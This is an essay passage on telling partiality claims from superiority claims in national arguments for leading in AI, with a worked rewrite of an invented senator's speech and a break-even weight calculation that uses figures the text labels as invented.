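# National Partiality and Claims of Superior National Values in Arguments for AI Leadership

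## Two different reasons for wanting one's own country to lead in AI

A politician who says "we must lead in AI" may mean either of two things. One is that a government ought to look after its own people, who will be safer and richer if their country is ahead. This is a *partiality claim*, the claim that a nation may, or must, give extra weight to its own people's interests. The other is that the whole world will do better if this country is ahead and its rival is not. This is a *superiority claim*, the claim that one nation's lead in AI would be better when everyone's interests count equally.

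People often hold both reasons, so it is easy to miss that each can be held without the other. A Canadian with no special concern for Americans can believe that the world would do best under an American lead. An American can want America in front for the sake of Americans, even while believing that the world would do best if nobody led. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) draws the same distinction. It argues against a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of cognitive work. The paper attacks the case from national self-interest, which holds that a state should race if racing is good for that state. Someone who thinks a state *morally* ought to race, and who gives people everywhere equal weight, has the more demanding task of showing that this state's victory would be much better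 for the world.

"Lead" can also mean several things. An AI lead matters if it is an advantage in AI capability, use or distribution large enough to change what one state can do to others, and speakers should say which kind they mean. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count five races between the United States and China: to build the most capable models, to use AI in defence and intelligence, to spread it through the economy, to supply the chips, data centres and standards that other countries rely on, and a race to the bottom on safety that both should avoid. The most extreme lead would be a "decisive strategic advantage", enough to let its holder dominate the world. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the view that a front runner could at some point hold its lead indefinitely. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) gives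 a reason to doubt this. The United States had about ten times China's AI computing infrastructure and drew $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024 against China's $9.3 billion, yet no lasting gap in capability followed. These two countries still come up more often than any other, and JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) calls the contest "fundamentally a two-country race", with America ahead in frontier models and advanced computing and China strong in engineers and cheap models. The two may not want the same kind of lead. Kyle Chan (2026), of the Brookings Institution, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers, who want to put AI to use and are building up everything from chips to applications.

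### Agent-relative and agent-neutral reasons

The difference between the two claims fits philosophers' distinction between *agent-neutral* and *agent-relative* reasons. Thomas Nagel drew the distinction in 1970 under other names, and Derek Parfit introduced the current terms in 1984. In Nagel's later wording, a reason is agent-neutral if one can give its general form without essential reference to the person who has it, and agent-relative otherwise.

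The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* explains this with a phone call. Suppose a woman has a reason to ring a friend because the call would make the friend happy. If what matters is that the call would make *someone* happy, the friendship is incidental, and a stranger who would enjoy the call as much gives her just as good a reason to ring. If what matters is that it would make *her friend* happy, the stranger drops out. The same two principles, rewritten for governments, look like this:

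Under the **agent-neutral** principle, every state has a reason to adopt any policy open to it that would make people's lives go better. Under the **agent-relative** principle, every state has a reason to adopt any policy open to it that would make its own people's lives go better.

The two principles differ in the if-clause, which in the agent-relative principle mentions *s*, the state that has the reason. (The requirement that the policy be open to *s* also mentions *s*, but it applies to every reason, so it does not make a principle agent-relative.) Neither principle makes the reason conclusive. A policy may help a state's own people and still be wrong because of what it does to others.

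Parfit distinguished agent-neutral theories, which give everyone common aims, from agent-relative theories, which give different people different aims. If an American lead in AI would be best for everyone, officials in Beijing also have a reason to want it and to help bring it about where they can. They may have to act differently from Americans, since people with a common aim can, as Parfit noted, be differently placed. Only Congress, for example, can vote money for an American laboratory. If the reason for an American lead is instead that it would be good for Americans, and the principle behind that reason is agent-relative, it gives officials in Beijing no reason to want that lead.

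Philip Pettit defined an agent-relative reason, roughly, as one that nobody can state in full without a pronoun referring back to the person whose reason it is. Pronouns therefore usually help to tell the two kinds of reason apart, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out a difficulty. Smith can restate "a beer would make me happy" as "a beer would make Smith happy", which removes the pronoun but leaves the reason just as self-regarding. A minister can do the same by replacing "this will make us richer" with "this will make Americans richer". If the minister would not expect a Brazilian official to treat American riches as a reason to help, the reason is still agent-relative. So a listener has to consider the principle behind a reason, as the entry does.

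Philosophers disagree about what the distinction between agent-neutral and agent-relative applies to. *Normative Reasons and the Agent-neutral/Relative Dichotomy* (Rønnow-Rasmussen 2009) lists writers who use it to sort values, reasons, rules, predicates or whole moral theories, and raises a challenge to the distinction between reasons before finding a possible defence of it. This probably matters little for judging a speech about AI. The useful question is who else would have to accept the reason offered, and we can ask it without first settling what kind of thing a reason is.

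An agent-relative reason for favouring one's own country doesn't imply that the country is better than others. A father who feeds his own children first need not think them better than the neighbours' children. In *The Limits of National Partiality*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan makes this point about nations: someone can accept that all people have equal worth and still hold that a relation between two of them gives each a special reason to favour the other. Philosophers dispute whether shared nationality is such a relation. But a speaker who relies on it doesn't have to show that the country is freer, kinder or wiser than any other, whereas a speaker who claims superiority has to show something of the kind, but need not be fond of the country.

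### Which claims a rival can make too

The agent-relative principle above begins "for every state", so it applies to all states, not just one. Philosophers call this feature *universality*. Anyone who judges that one agent has a reason must judge the same of any other agent in relevantly similar circumstances. Egoism, the theory that each person should pursue his or her own good, is both fully agent-relative and universal in this sense.

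The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Patriotism* (2009) describes Marcia Baron's defence of a moderate patriotism, which holds that, within limits and on certain matters, it is good for an American to put American interests first. By the same reasoning, the entry explains, it is good for a Cuban to put Cuban interests first. Applied to AI, this means that China may favour the Chinese to the same extent that the United States may favour Americans. An American who relies on this permission may oppose China's efforts and try to outdo them, but cannot condemn them on the ground that China is favouring its own people.

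The superiority claim, by contrast, rests on an impartial principle, but its conclusion names a particular country. The claim that the world would do better under an American lead than a Chinese one contradicts the reverse claim, and both are false if it would make no difference which country led. An American and a Chinese official can each say that they may favour their own people without contradicting each other, even if their policies conflict. But if each says that the world needs his country to lead, at least one of them is mistaken, and only evidence about how the two states would use the power can show which.

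A third position borrows from both. McMahan mentions nationalists who think that partiality is justified only for their own nation and that everyone else has a duty to submit. He says this view is not worth discussing, and as moral philosophy it probably is not, but it is a useful warning because it can be stated without "we" or "our": "every state has a reason to promote American interests". This claim is agent-neutral in form, since the reason is supposed to hold for all states. But the encyclopedia entry on reasons distinguishes agent-neutrality from *generality*, the absence of proper names, and the claim is not general because it names America. A real superiority claim needs more than an agent-neutral form. It must give Brazilians' and Americans' interests equal weight and then find that an American lead is better overall.

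A partiality claim gives a country's own citizens a reason to want it to lead in AI, but it gives none to people outside the United States and China, who make up nearly four-fifths of the world's population. A superiority claim, if true, gives all of those people a reason to welcome the leader. Any government that wants allies therefore has a motive to present its partiality claim as a superiority claim, though the people who do so may well be sincere.

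### Attachment to "our values", and fear of domination

Two further arguments for leading in AI are easy to mistake for the superiority claim because each involves values or a dangerous rival. But neither has to depend on one country being better for the world than others.

The demand that AI should carry "our values" can express either partiality or a claim of superiority. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of US congressional hearings held in 2023 and 2024, uses the term "AI nationalism" for the belief that American companies are building technology that promotes the country's culture, values and interests. Promoting American interests is partiality, but promoting American values could be a superiority claim, if the speaker thinks that free expression, say, is good for people anywhere. It could also come from attachment, because Americans grew up with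 these values and would like to go on living by them. Such attachment gives them an agent-relative reason. The encyclopedia uses almost the same case as an example, a principle on which the demands of an agent's own culture are sometimes a reason to act.

It matters which reason a speaker has in mind. One complaint at the hearings was that the Chinese insist on AI that reinforces the core values of the Chinese Communist Party. If Americans want their AI to carry American values *because those values are American*, then China is doing the same thing. To criticize China for this, the speaker has to say what is wrong with the Party's values, perhaps that censorship and surveillance make people worse off. That is a claim of superiority, which evidence can support or undermine.

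Attachment to one's country also justifies less than people tend to think. George Orwell described patriotism as devotion to a place and a way of life that one thinks best but has no wish to impose on others, and he contrasted it with nationalism, which seeks power and prestige. Such patriotism is a reason to keep foreign AI from crowding out one's own way of life, but hardly a reason for Kenya to run its schools on American models. The American case is hard to classify. The political theorist John Schaar thought that dedication to a set of principles binds Americans together, as blood or religion binds other nations. Someone loyal to a country in that way loves principles they believe hold for everybody, and may not know whether those principles matter to them because they are true or because they are their own. It might help to ask how pleased they would be if Danish AI spread the same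 principles further.

The other argument is self-defence. A state may want to lead, or at least not to fall behind, because it fears what a rival would do with a large enough advantage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that the mere possibility of one country reaching dominance through AI could set off an intense *security dilemma*, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind. People in the United States usually describe the danger in terms of the rival's character, warning that an authoritarian state would abolish free elections and make its control permanent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that fear and add that an opposing state with a decisive advantage would be a grave threat even if it did none of this. The added point does not depend on anyone's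 values, so China can make the same argument about the United States, and India can make it about both.

Their reconstruction of the case for racing makes the symmetry visible. They set it out as a prisoner's dilemma between two states, with these payoffs (only the order of the numbers matters):

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
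| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Whatever B does, A gains by racing, since 4 is more than 3 and 2 is more than 0. The same holds for B, so both race and end with 2 each, when they could have had 3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this picture, mainly because it leaves out the dangers of the race itself. Even if it is right, the payoffs are the same for both states, so the United States and China have the same reason to race. The table doesn't include which state is a democracy or what happens to people who live in neither, so it cannot show that the world should prefer one winner to the other.

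Self-defence has a moral force that plain favouritism lacks, because even someone who counts everyone's interests equally can agree that no people should have to live at another's mercy. But that principle justifies only preventing domination, which might be achieved through parity or an agreement that neither side will seek a decisive advantage. A state that still seeks such an advantage for itself gives its rivals reason to fear domination.

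### The order of the steps

A reader can first rewrite such an argument without "we" and "our" to see whether its premises support the partiality claim or the superiority claim. The reader can then judge the partiality claim by what fellow citizens owe one another and what they owe foreigners, and the superiority claim by how the country's lead would affect everyone. Loyalty can distort judgments of superiority, so it helps to know how loyal citizens come to think well of their country and what experiments have found about this. To help correct for that distortion, the reader can substitute another country while keeping the facts the same, and ask what would change the speaker's mind and which policies would follow. The same steps should apply to American and Chinese arguments.

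## Step one: write the argument out without "we" and "our"

The word "we" makes partiality and superiority claims hard to tell apart, because a speaker can use it without specifying who is included. *National deixis in the media* notes that linguists take it for granted that the word's meaning depends on context. In *Banal nationalism* (1995), the social psychologist Michael Billig examined how politicians use this ambiguity. When President George H. W. Bush announced the attack on Iraqi forces in January 1991, "we" sometimes meant Americans, sometimes meant the whole coalition, and in places could have meant either. He mentioned particular American soldiers and said that "America and the world" were grateful to them and their families. Billig argues that as long as nobody specifies who "we" are, the interests of a party, a government, a nation and the world can all seem to coincide.

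Both sides in a conflict can present their own interests as the world's. After the Falklands War of 1982, Margaret Thatcher told her supporters that Britain had fought to show that aggression does not pay, while Argentine news had called the invasion a rebirth of Argentine values and of Western ideals. A nation's interests do sometimes coincide with the world's, and rewriting the argument without "we" and "our" makes it possible to check whether they do.

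### The procedure

1. Write down what the speaker wants done, and then every reason the speaker gives for it, one claim to a sentence.
2. Replace "we", "our" and "the enemy" with names or descriptions. Take each occurrence separately, since the same speaker may mean Americans in one sentence and humanity in the next.
3. Add any premises that the conclusion still needs.
4. See whether the conclusion still follows for a reader in Brazil or Kenya.

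"Lead" and "win" also need replacing, because there are several kinds of AI lead. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, would ask three questions about any supposed lead: is it large enough to defeat the other side's countermeasures, can its holder deploy it at scale, and will it outlast the next model release? If the speaker doesn't make clear which kind they mean, it is best to write down the most likely one and mark it as a guess.

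Supplying the missing premises is harder. Philosophers call an argument with an unstated premise an *enthymeme*. Jacquette (1996), in *Charity and the Reiteration Problem for Enthymemes*, observed that anyone can make an enthymeme valid by adding a premise that repeats the argument in if-then form, such as "if AI will make Americans richer, then America should lead". He didn't think we could ban such premises altogether, but this one doesn't help someone who doubts the argument, because it only restates the step they doubt.

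A more general premise is usually more useful because a listener can test it on other cases. The textbook chapter *Arguments IV* gives the example of Avery, who wants a killer jailed for life. Avery may be assuming that *anyone* who kills someone else should go to jail for life, and a listener can ask whether Avery still accepts that premise when the killing is in self-defence. The matching premise in the AI argument might be that a government should adopt whichever policy makes its own people richest, and a listener can ask whether the speaker still accepts it when the government is China's.

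Names belong in the factual premises, but the moral premise should not contain them. The political philosopher John Rawls asked that principles avoid both proper names and "rigged definite descriptions", as quoted on the website Quotewise. "The country that first put people on the Moon should lead in AI" contains no name, but the description fits only one country, and the speaker probably chose it for that reason.

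The test uses a Brazilian or Kenyan reader because replacing "us" with "Americans" does not by itself make a reason impartial. Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose without knowing who they will be, has a similar purpose. The reader should ask whether the premises give *her* a reason to want the United States to lead. Agreeing with the argument is not enough, because a Kenyan can accept all of a partiality argument and still conclude that her own government should help the Americans, buy from both sides, or hope that neither wins, whichever is best for Kenyans.

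### A speech rewritten

Suppose an American senator gives this speech, which is invented:

> We have to win the AI race. If we lead, our workers will get the new industries and our soldiers will be safer. If the enemy leads, it will use AI to spy on people and silence them, here and everywhere else. We believe in freedom, and they don't. So we should build as fast as we can, and nobody should ask us to slow down.

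Taking "lead" to mean having the most capable AI models, a listener might write it out as follows:

- If American companies have the most capable models, American workers will get the new industries and American soldiers will be safer.
- If Chinese companies have the most capable models, the Chinese government will use them to spy on people and silence them, in the United States and everywhere else.
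- Americans believe in freedom, and the Chinese government does not.
- Therefore American companies should build AI as fast as they can, and nobody should ask them to slow down.

"We" meant the American public in one place and a handful of companies in another. The replacement for "they" was a guess, since the senator could have meant the Chinese people, though that would make the claim much harder to defend. "The enemy" became "the Chinese government", which need not be Kenya's enemy.

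The sentence about workers and soldiers supports a partiality claim. To reach her conclusion from it, the senator needs the moral premise that a government should do what is best for its own people, at least within limits. She also needs the factual premise that building as fast as possible is best for Americans, after accounting for the risks of going fast. Even if both premises are true, they give the Kenyan reader no reason to want an American lead.

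The sentence about spying is different, since it concerns people everywhere. If it is true, and if a Kenyan's freedom matters as much as an American's, the Kenyan has a reason to fear a Chinese lead. To make that a reason to want American companies to build as fast as they can, the senator needs at least three more premises: that an American lead would not do comparable harm to Kenyans, that one of the two countries has to lead, and that building fast will prevent a Chinese lead. Bauschard makes a similar complaint about a real argument, from an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. He agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he calls the step from "China is authoritarian" and "China might lead" to Chinese military domination an "incomplete link chain". Drones, for example, require minerals, factories, engineers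 and supply chains as well as AI.

The remaining line, about freedom, compares what one country's people believe with what another country's government believes. The senator needs a further premise, that a state whose citizens value freedom will use its power abroad in ways that respect foreigners' freedom. That may be true, but it is a claim about how states behave abroad, and the senator has offered no evidence for it.

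The speech contains two incomplete arguments for the same conclusion. An American listener may be moved mainly by the jobs and come away feeling that the senator has shown something about what is good for the world. American jobs count when everyone's interests count equally, but only as benefits to about 4 percent of humanity.

### The break-even weight

Arguments for an AI lead vary in how much favouritism towards compatriots they need, from none to a great deal. The *break-even weight* measures how many times as much a compatriot's interests must count as a foreigner's for the conclusion to follow.

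**Every welfare figure in the example below is invented.** The figures show the average person's gain from AI under each outcome, in units worth the same to everybody. (Dollars would not work, since a dollar is worth more to a poor person.) "Shared development" means that neither the United States nor China gets far enough ahead to dominate the other. "Third countries" are all other countries.

| Invented gain per head | Americans (0.34 billion) | Chinese (1.41 billion) | People in third countries (6.45 billion) | Total, everyone counted equally |
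|---|---|---|---|---|
| US lead | 10 | 2 | 4 | 32.02 |
| Shared development | 6 | 6 | 5 | 42.75 |
| Chinese lead | 3 | 8 | 3 | 31.65 |

The populations are rounded from real figures. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Growth in the U.S. Resident Population* gives 341.8 million Americans in July 2025. For China, the survey figures that Wang (2026) reports in *National statistics bureau releases population survey results* add up to about 1.41 billion. *Projections by countries*, from the French demographic institute INED, gives a world population of 8.23 billion. By these figures, third countries have about 6.48 billion people rather than 6.45 billion, but the difference is too small to change the break-even weights below.

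Each total is the sum of every group's gain per head multiplied by its population. For the US lead, that is 10 × 0.34 + 2 × 1.41 + 4 × 6.45 = 32.02. Shared development has the highest total by a wide margin when everyone counts equally.

How much more would an American have to count for the US lead to come out on top? Compared with shared development, each American gains 4 from a US lead, or 1.36 for all Americans together. Each Chinese person loses 4 and each person in third countries loses 1, which comes to 12.09. The break-even weight is the foreigners' total loss divided by the compatriots' total gain:

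12.09 ÷ 1.36 ≈ 8.9

An American would have to count about nine times as much as anyone else. But if the only alternative is a Chinese lead, the senator doesn't need to favour Americans, since the US lead's 32.02 is slightly more than the Chinese lead's 31.65. An impartial Kenyan who accepted these figures could prefer the US lead to the Chinese one and still think it much worse than shared development.

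The result therefore depends on the alternative the speaker has in mind, which speakers often leave out. The invented senator compares an American lead only with a Chinese one. But her conclusion that nobody should ask American companies to slow down would also rule out an agreement to develop AI at a shared pace, which she hasn't argued against. When rewriting an argument, it helps to write "rather than" after the conclusion and see what the speaker could put there.

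The result also depends largely on third countries, because most people live in them. Suppose their gain under a US lead is 3 per head instead of 4, with everything else unchanged. The total for a US lead falls to 25.57, well below the total for a Chinese lead, and an American must now count about 3.6 times as much as a foreigner for the US lead to be preferable. At equal weights, even a drop in the third-country gain from 4 to 3.9 puts the Chinese lead ahead. Gains to Americans have far less effect. For the US lead to match shared development at equal weights, the third-country gain would have to rise from 4 to about 5.7, or the American gain from 10 to about 42. Someone who claims that a US lead would be best for the world should therefore spend much of the argument on what would happen in places like Brazil and Kenya.

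If a Chinese speaker does the same sum with these invented figures, a Chinese person would have to count about 5 times as much as a foreigner for a Chinese lead to beat shared development. Each Chinese person gains only 2 from the switch, but the required weight is lower than the American one because there are about four times as many Chinese people as Americans. This doesn't mean the Chinese are more entitled to favour one another, because a break-even weight measures how much favouritism an argument requires, not how much is morally permissible. Some defenders of partiality would also object to the multiplication, because they see what compatriots owe one another as a set of particular duties.

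Nobody has welfare figures like these for real AI policies, so a weight of 8.9 calculated from guesses is also a guess. The calculation can still be useful if it gets a speaker to estimate the effects on compatriots and on foreigners separately. The 2023 version of Circular A-4, the US federal guidance on weighing the costs and benefits of regulations, included a similar separation. It allowed agencies to count some effects on noncitizens living abroad. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4*, it recommended that an agency making a global analysis also report the effects on US citizens and residents, unless it could not reasonably separate them.

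### Being fair to the speaker

Some patriotic lines are not arguments. Someone holding a banner that says "America must win" may only be expressing a hope. A critic could read it as the claim that foreigners' interests count for nothing, but hardly anyone believes that. *Arguments IV* warns that identifying someone's hidden premises is "always somewhat speculative", and that even Avery may just be having a knee-jerk reaction. When there is only a slogan to go on, it is better to look for a longer speech by the same person than to refute a premise they never stated.

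Readers can make the same mistake with the break-even weight. A senator whose argument needs a weight of 8.9 may not think that an American is worth nine foreigners. She may expect a US lead to help Brazil far more than the listener expects, or she may never have considered shared development.

A reader can also be too generous. The philosopher Trudy Govier, in *The Problem of Missing Premises*, considers how wanting to be polite and fair may lead us to rework a person's argument. Her *A Dialogic Exercise* presents a disagreement about how far to go. Charmides is interested in the subject, so he wants the strongest case for the conclusion and will add claims and evidence to get it, an approach now called "steelmanning". Lysis wants to know how well the arguer's own premises support the arguer's conclusion, so he keeps to what the arguer probably knows and believes.

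Both approaches are reasonable, but they serve different purposes. Suppose a listener completes the invented speech with the premise that everyone's freedom counts equally, and the senator has said elsewhere that she was not elected to worry about Kenyans. The improved argument may be a good reason to support her policy, but it is not her argument, and she should get no credit for an impartiality she would reject. A listener deciding about the policy can use the stronger version, while one deciding whether the senator has made her case should add only premises she would accept.

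A politician who wants votes at home also has a motive to do the opposite and make an impartial case sound partial. She may believe that an American lead would be best for the world, but talk about American jobs because her voters care about them. How often this happens is hard to say, since listeners can't hear her reasons. At one of the hearings that *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* examines, Senator Chris Coons wondered "how we promote AI that reinforces and strengthens open markets, open societies, and democracy". His "we" is presumably the United States, yet a Kenyan who cares about open societies could share the aim. This one sentence doesn't show whether he had in mind an impartial case or an attachment to American ways of doing things.

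A listener who suspects an impartial case under the patriotic wording can cross out every line that matters only to compatriots and see what is left. In the invented speech, this removes the lines about workers and soldiers but leaves the claim about spying, along with the premises it still needs. That claim deserves an answer even from someone who dislikes the rest of the speech. It would also help to know what the senator says in Nairobi, where an appeal to American workers' jobs is unlikely to persuade anyone.

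## Step two: judge the claim that a nation may favour its own people

The partiality claim doesn't require one nation to be better than another. McMahan compares what people owe their nation with what they owe their parents. A son may owe gratitude to ordinary parents, and a citizen may likewise owe something to a country she thinks worse than its neighbours, because it gave her a language, a culture and much of what makes a decent life possible. McMahan argues that, other things being equal, a nation of unusually admirable people would have no stronger reason than any other to favour its own. But he allows that a group could be so unworthy of loyalty that its members lose the permission to favour their own.

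A critic of the partiality claim therefore has to ask why shared nationality should be a reason for favour. In *The justification of national partiality* (1997), Thomas Hurka asks whether favouring compatriots is more like caring more about one's own family, which people commonly approve of, or caring more about one's own race, which they mostly condemn.

### Why compatriots might count for more

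The political philosopher David Miller thinks that nationality can create duties in roughly the way friendship does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nationalism* gives two conditions for a relationship to create duties. The relationship must be valuable in itself, so that simply being in it makes people's lives better, and the duties must be part of what the relationship is. Friendship meets both conditions, and it meets the second because someone who would never give anything up to help you isn't much of a friend. *Reasonable partiality towards compatriots* (Miller, 2005) argues that nations meet both conditions too, and adds a third, that the group must not be founded on injustice.

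Another, simpler reason for fellow citizens to favour one another is that each benefits when the others obey the law and pay their taxes. In Miller's view, shared nationality explains why they may also give money to people who will never repay it. If AI puts a 60-year-old translator out of work, her compatriots may owe her support even though she is unlikely to contribute much more in tax.

The obvious objection is that friends know each other, while most compatriots never meet. Compatriots mainly share a language, customs and values, and McMahan doubts that such similarity can create duties. Some compatriots don't hold those values, and many foreigners do. He imagines two philosophers who both love rational argument. If that shared love alone gave them special duties to each other, either could escape them by converting to mysticism.

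Nils Holtug defends a more general objection in *The Cosmopolitan Strikes Back*, that departures from global equality rest on morally arbitrary facts, such as where someone was born. In his reply, which a course website lists as *A Response to Miller on Nationality and Global Equality*, Miller says that calling nationality "morally arbitrary" begs the question. That seems fair, because they disagree about whether nationality matters morally, but it doesn't resolve the worry about strangers.

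Hurka instead bases partiality on shared history. As Davis (2021) summarises the view in *Scope Restrictions, National Partiality, and War*, people may favour those with whom they have done good or suffered evil. The reason is stronger the more they have interacted and the more good they have produced. This helps with the worry about strangers, because the amount of good may make up for the lack of contact. For example, British taxpayers have kept a national health service going since 1948, though few of them have met.

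Such histories don't always match citizenship. Goodin (1988), in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, had earlier made a similar objection to theories that treat a state as a club for mutual benefit. Guest workers may contribute for years without getting a member's rights, while people born with severe disabilities keep theirs even if they never contribute as much as they receive. Hurka's view depends on what people have done together rather than on how much each contributed, so it may avoid the objection about disabled people, but it doesn't avoid the one about guest workers. A Chinese engineer who has worked in a Californian laboratory for fifteen years has probably done more good together with Americans than an American who turned eighteen last week. A defender of Hurka could accept this and favour the engineer too, but then the view supports favouring collaborators, some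 of whom are foreign.

Goodin's own defence starts instead from the assumption that everyone has the same general duties to everyone else. He then asks how people could best carry them out. If hundreds of bathers swam out to save one drowning man, they would get in each other's way and more people might drown, so it is better to appoint a lifeguard. Hospital patients likewise do better with a particular doctor than with a small share of every doctor's time. Goodin thinks national borders similarly give each person a government that is responsible for protecting him or her.

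This means his version rests on an agent-neutral reason, even though the duty it supports sounds agent-relative. On his view, the American government has a duty to look after Americans because people everywhere are safer and better off if each has a government of their own to look after them. That reason doesn't mention America, so a Brazilian can accept it as readily as an American.

It also means that the priority of compatriots depends on how well the whole arrangement works. If a hospital admits a patient without assigning a doctor, all its doctors are responsible for that patient, and Goodin argues that all states are likewise responsible for refugees. If a state has too few resources for its people, other states should help it or change the arrangement. And a government may press its own citizens' claims hard only if it can presume that everyone else also has a competent protector,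 much as lawyers may fight hard for their clients only if the other side also has a lawyer. Goodin concluded that in the world of 1988 it was "often—perhaps ordinarily—wrong" to put compatriots first. On this view, if the Kenyan government has too few experts or too little bargaining power to protect Kenyans from harmful AI systems, the American and Chinese governments are partly responsible for protecting them. So the defence of national partiality that foreigners could most easily accept gives the least support to the countries that lead in AI.

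McMahan objects that efficiency is the wrong kind of reason for partiality. Parents don't think they have special duties to their children because this shares out childcare well, or that those duties would end if another scheme were better for children in general. The objection may have less force when applied to governments than to parents, since officials do hold assigned jobs. It is more troubling in the case of an ordinary citizen who feels she owes her compatriots something whoever is in office.

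### What the permission covers, and where it stops

Despite these disagreements, all three defences allow a government to spend its taxes on its own people first, protect them first and give their problems most of its attention, at least when the world's arrangements work tolerably well. Galston (2018), in *In defense of a reasonable patriotism*, uses two cases to show that this priority has limits. If his son and a stranger are both drowning and he can save only one, he may save his son. But if he is walking his son to school and sees another boy drowning, he must stop to help, even if his son misses an exam as a result. Galston argues that governments, likewise, should sometimes prevent a great evil abroad when doing so requires only a modest sacrifice at home. He adds that people favour their own side too much, so they should take care to give impartial claims due weight.

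A government's permission to favour its own people is still more limited when doing so would cause harm. McMahan thinks a parent may save his own child instead of two strangers' children, but may not kill an innocent child to get organs for his own two. He expects the limits on favouring compatriots to be even stricter, because the ties between compatriots are weaker than those within families. Miller also allows a state more partiality in giving aid than in respecting basic rights, and thinks it may not violate those rights abroad even for a large benefit at home.

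Goodin also points out that states must in some ways treat foreigners *better* than their own citizens. Under the international law he describes, a government could conscript its citizens but not foreigners, and could let a factory's fumes damage its own people's property but not property across the border. American law capped the liability of nuclear operators at $560 million. Goodin says that if a reactor in Detroit had melted down and contaminated Canada, the cap would not have limited what Canadians could recover under international law.

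Some nationalists recognise no such limits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls their view "morally unbounded", in contrast to bounded partiality, which rules out significant harm to outsiders. It also lists among nationalism's central beliefs the view that the world's political arrangements should allow *every* nation to govern itself. Anyone who believes this has a reason not to dominate other nations, even gently. Partiality probably doesn't justify deception either. A father may spend his savings on his daughter, but he may not trick the neighbours out of theirs, and a government that misleads Kenyans about what an AI system does with their data does something similar.

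### Three acts

**Funding domestic AI** is the easiest to defend. A government that pays for computing centres or research at home is mostly giving its people a benefit, and partiality is easiest to justify when giving benefits. But if the money pays for a system that could help criminals attack hospitals anywhere, the risk crosses borders and the case starts to resemble Goodin's factory fumes. Americans can perhaps accept that danger for themselves in return for the gains, but they can't accept it on behalf of Canadians, so permission to fund AI doesn't automatically include permission to build it carelessly.

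**Denying chips to a rival** is harder to classify. Refusing to sell looks like withholding a benefit, and Goodin mentions that people are normally free to withdraw trade unless they have promised otherwise. But he also observes, about a different case, that whether an act harms people or merely fails to help them depends on how well off they would have been without the act. A Chinese hospital that never had access to American chips is in a different position from one that built its equipment around them. It also matters whether the ban covers only a country's own products or forces companies elsewhere to stop selling too, since the latter interferes with deals between other people.

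The purpose of withholding chips also matters. If Washington withholds them because the Chinese army would use them in weapons, it is protecting Americans from a threat, and any loss to Chinese patients is a side effect that it should try to keep small. But if it withholds them to keep China poorer and Americans ahead, the harm to Chinese people is the means to the benefit. Harm is also the means in McMahan's organ case, which is far more extreme, and partiality does much less to justify acts of that kind.

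**Seeking lasting military dominance** goes furthest beyond what national partiality permits. Davis argues that ties between compatriots, like ties between colleagues, justify favouritism only over certain goods and in certain settings. Someone may have a special reason to help a colleague with his work, for example, but not with his hobbies. Davis counts war among the settings where compatriots may come first. But permission to favour them in a war doesn't extend to making every other country permanently unable to resist.

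A defender might answer that a dominant state harms nobody if it never uses its power. A critic of Goodin made a related point, that on his theory a poor state might do well to become a rich state's colony. Goodin replied that this would follow only if the poor state's people had no very strong interest in governing themselves and the colonial power really did protect them and not exploit them. He suspected that people find the idea absurd because they doubt that one or other of these conditions would hold. Much the same doubts apply to a country that proposes to dominate the rest of the world through AI, even with good intentions. If it says that it must dominate or its rival will, it is arguing from self-defence, not partiality.

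### The cost of saying it openly

An open appeal to partiality can persuade a foreigner that a government is acting within its rights, but not that she should want it to succeed. McMahan says that special relations are facts that anyone can in principle recognise, but that they matter less, if at all, to people outside them. A neighbour can see why a father pays for his daughter's piano lessons without having any reason to contribute.

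The American government can offer a Kenyan official something in return, such as cheap computing power or military protection. That gives her a reason to cooperate, but a better offer from Beijing would outweigh it. Open bargaining lets both sides know what they are getting, and neither has to pretend. But it is expensive, and it gives her no reason to hope that America stays ahead once the deal ends.

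Goodin's defence gives foreigners a reason to accept that America looks after Americans, but the same reason supports every government being able to look after its own people. It doesn't favour an American lead over a Chinese one, or over no lead at all, and it counts against any lead that leaves other governments unable to protect their citizens.

A politician who needs foreign support may therefore switch to the superiority claim. The switch is easy because, as McMahan notes, nationalists often believe that their compatriots' fine character gives everyone a reason to favour them. If their character were that fine, foreigners would have such a reason, but it would not be the agent-relative kind that comes from belonging to the nation. The politician may be switching for tactical reasons, or, as the philosopher Simon Keller would suspect, loyalty may already have convinced him that his country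 is better. Either way, the permission to favour compatriots doesn't support his new claim, and he owes the Kenyan official evidence about what his country's lead would do for Kenyans.

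## Step three: judge the claim that its lead would be better for everyone

Suppose the invented senator flies to Nairobi and tells a Kenyan official that an American lead in AI would be good for Kenyans as well. To show this, the senator needs five things to hold:

1. The leading country has better institutions than its rival, by a standard that outsiders can accept.
2. Those institutions control how officials and companies use the AI.
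3. A state that governs its own people well will also treat foreigners well.
4. The country's lead would be better than every other available outcome, including those in which nobody leads.
5. Pursuing the lead would not destroy what made it worth having.

A Chinese speaker who makes the claim for China needs the same five. Each is necessary, so strong evidence that a country governs itself well can't make up for missing evidence about how it would treat Kenyans.

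### Are the institutions better?

To settle this, the official will want a measure that neither government designed, rather than the senator's assurance that Americans love freedom. Two organisations publish one every year. V-Dem, a research project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, asks experts on each country, typically five or more, to score features of its politics such as media censorship. Its Liberal Democracy Index combines many of these scores into a number between 0 and 1 that reflects elections, civil liberties, and how far courts and the legislature can restrain the executive. Freedom House, a nonprofit in Washington, scores political rights and civil liberties out of 100, using a method based largely on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

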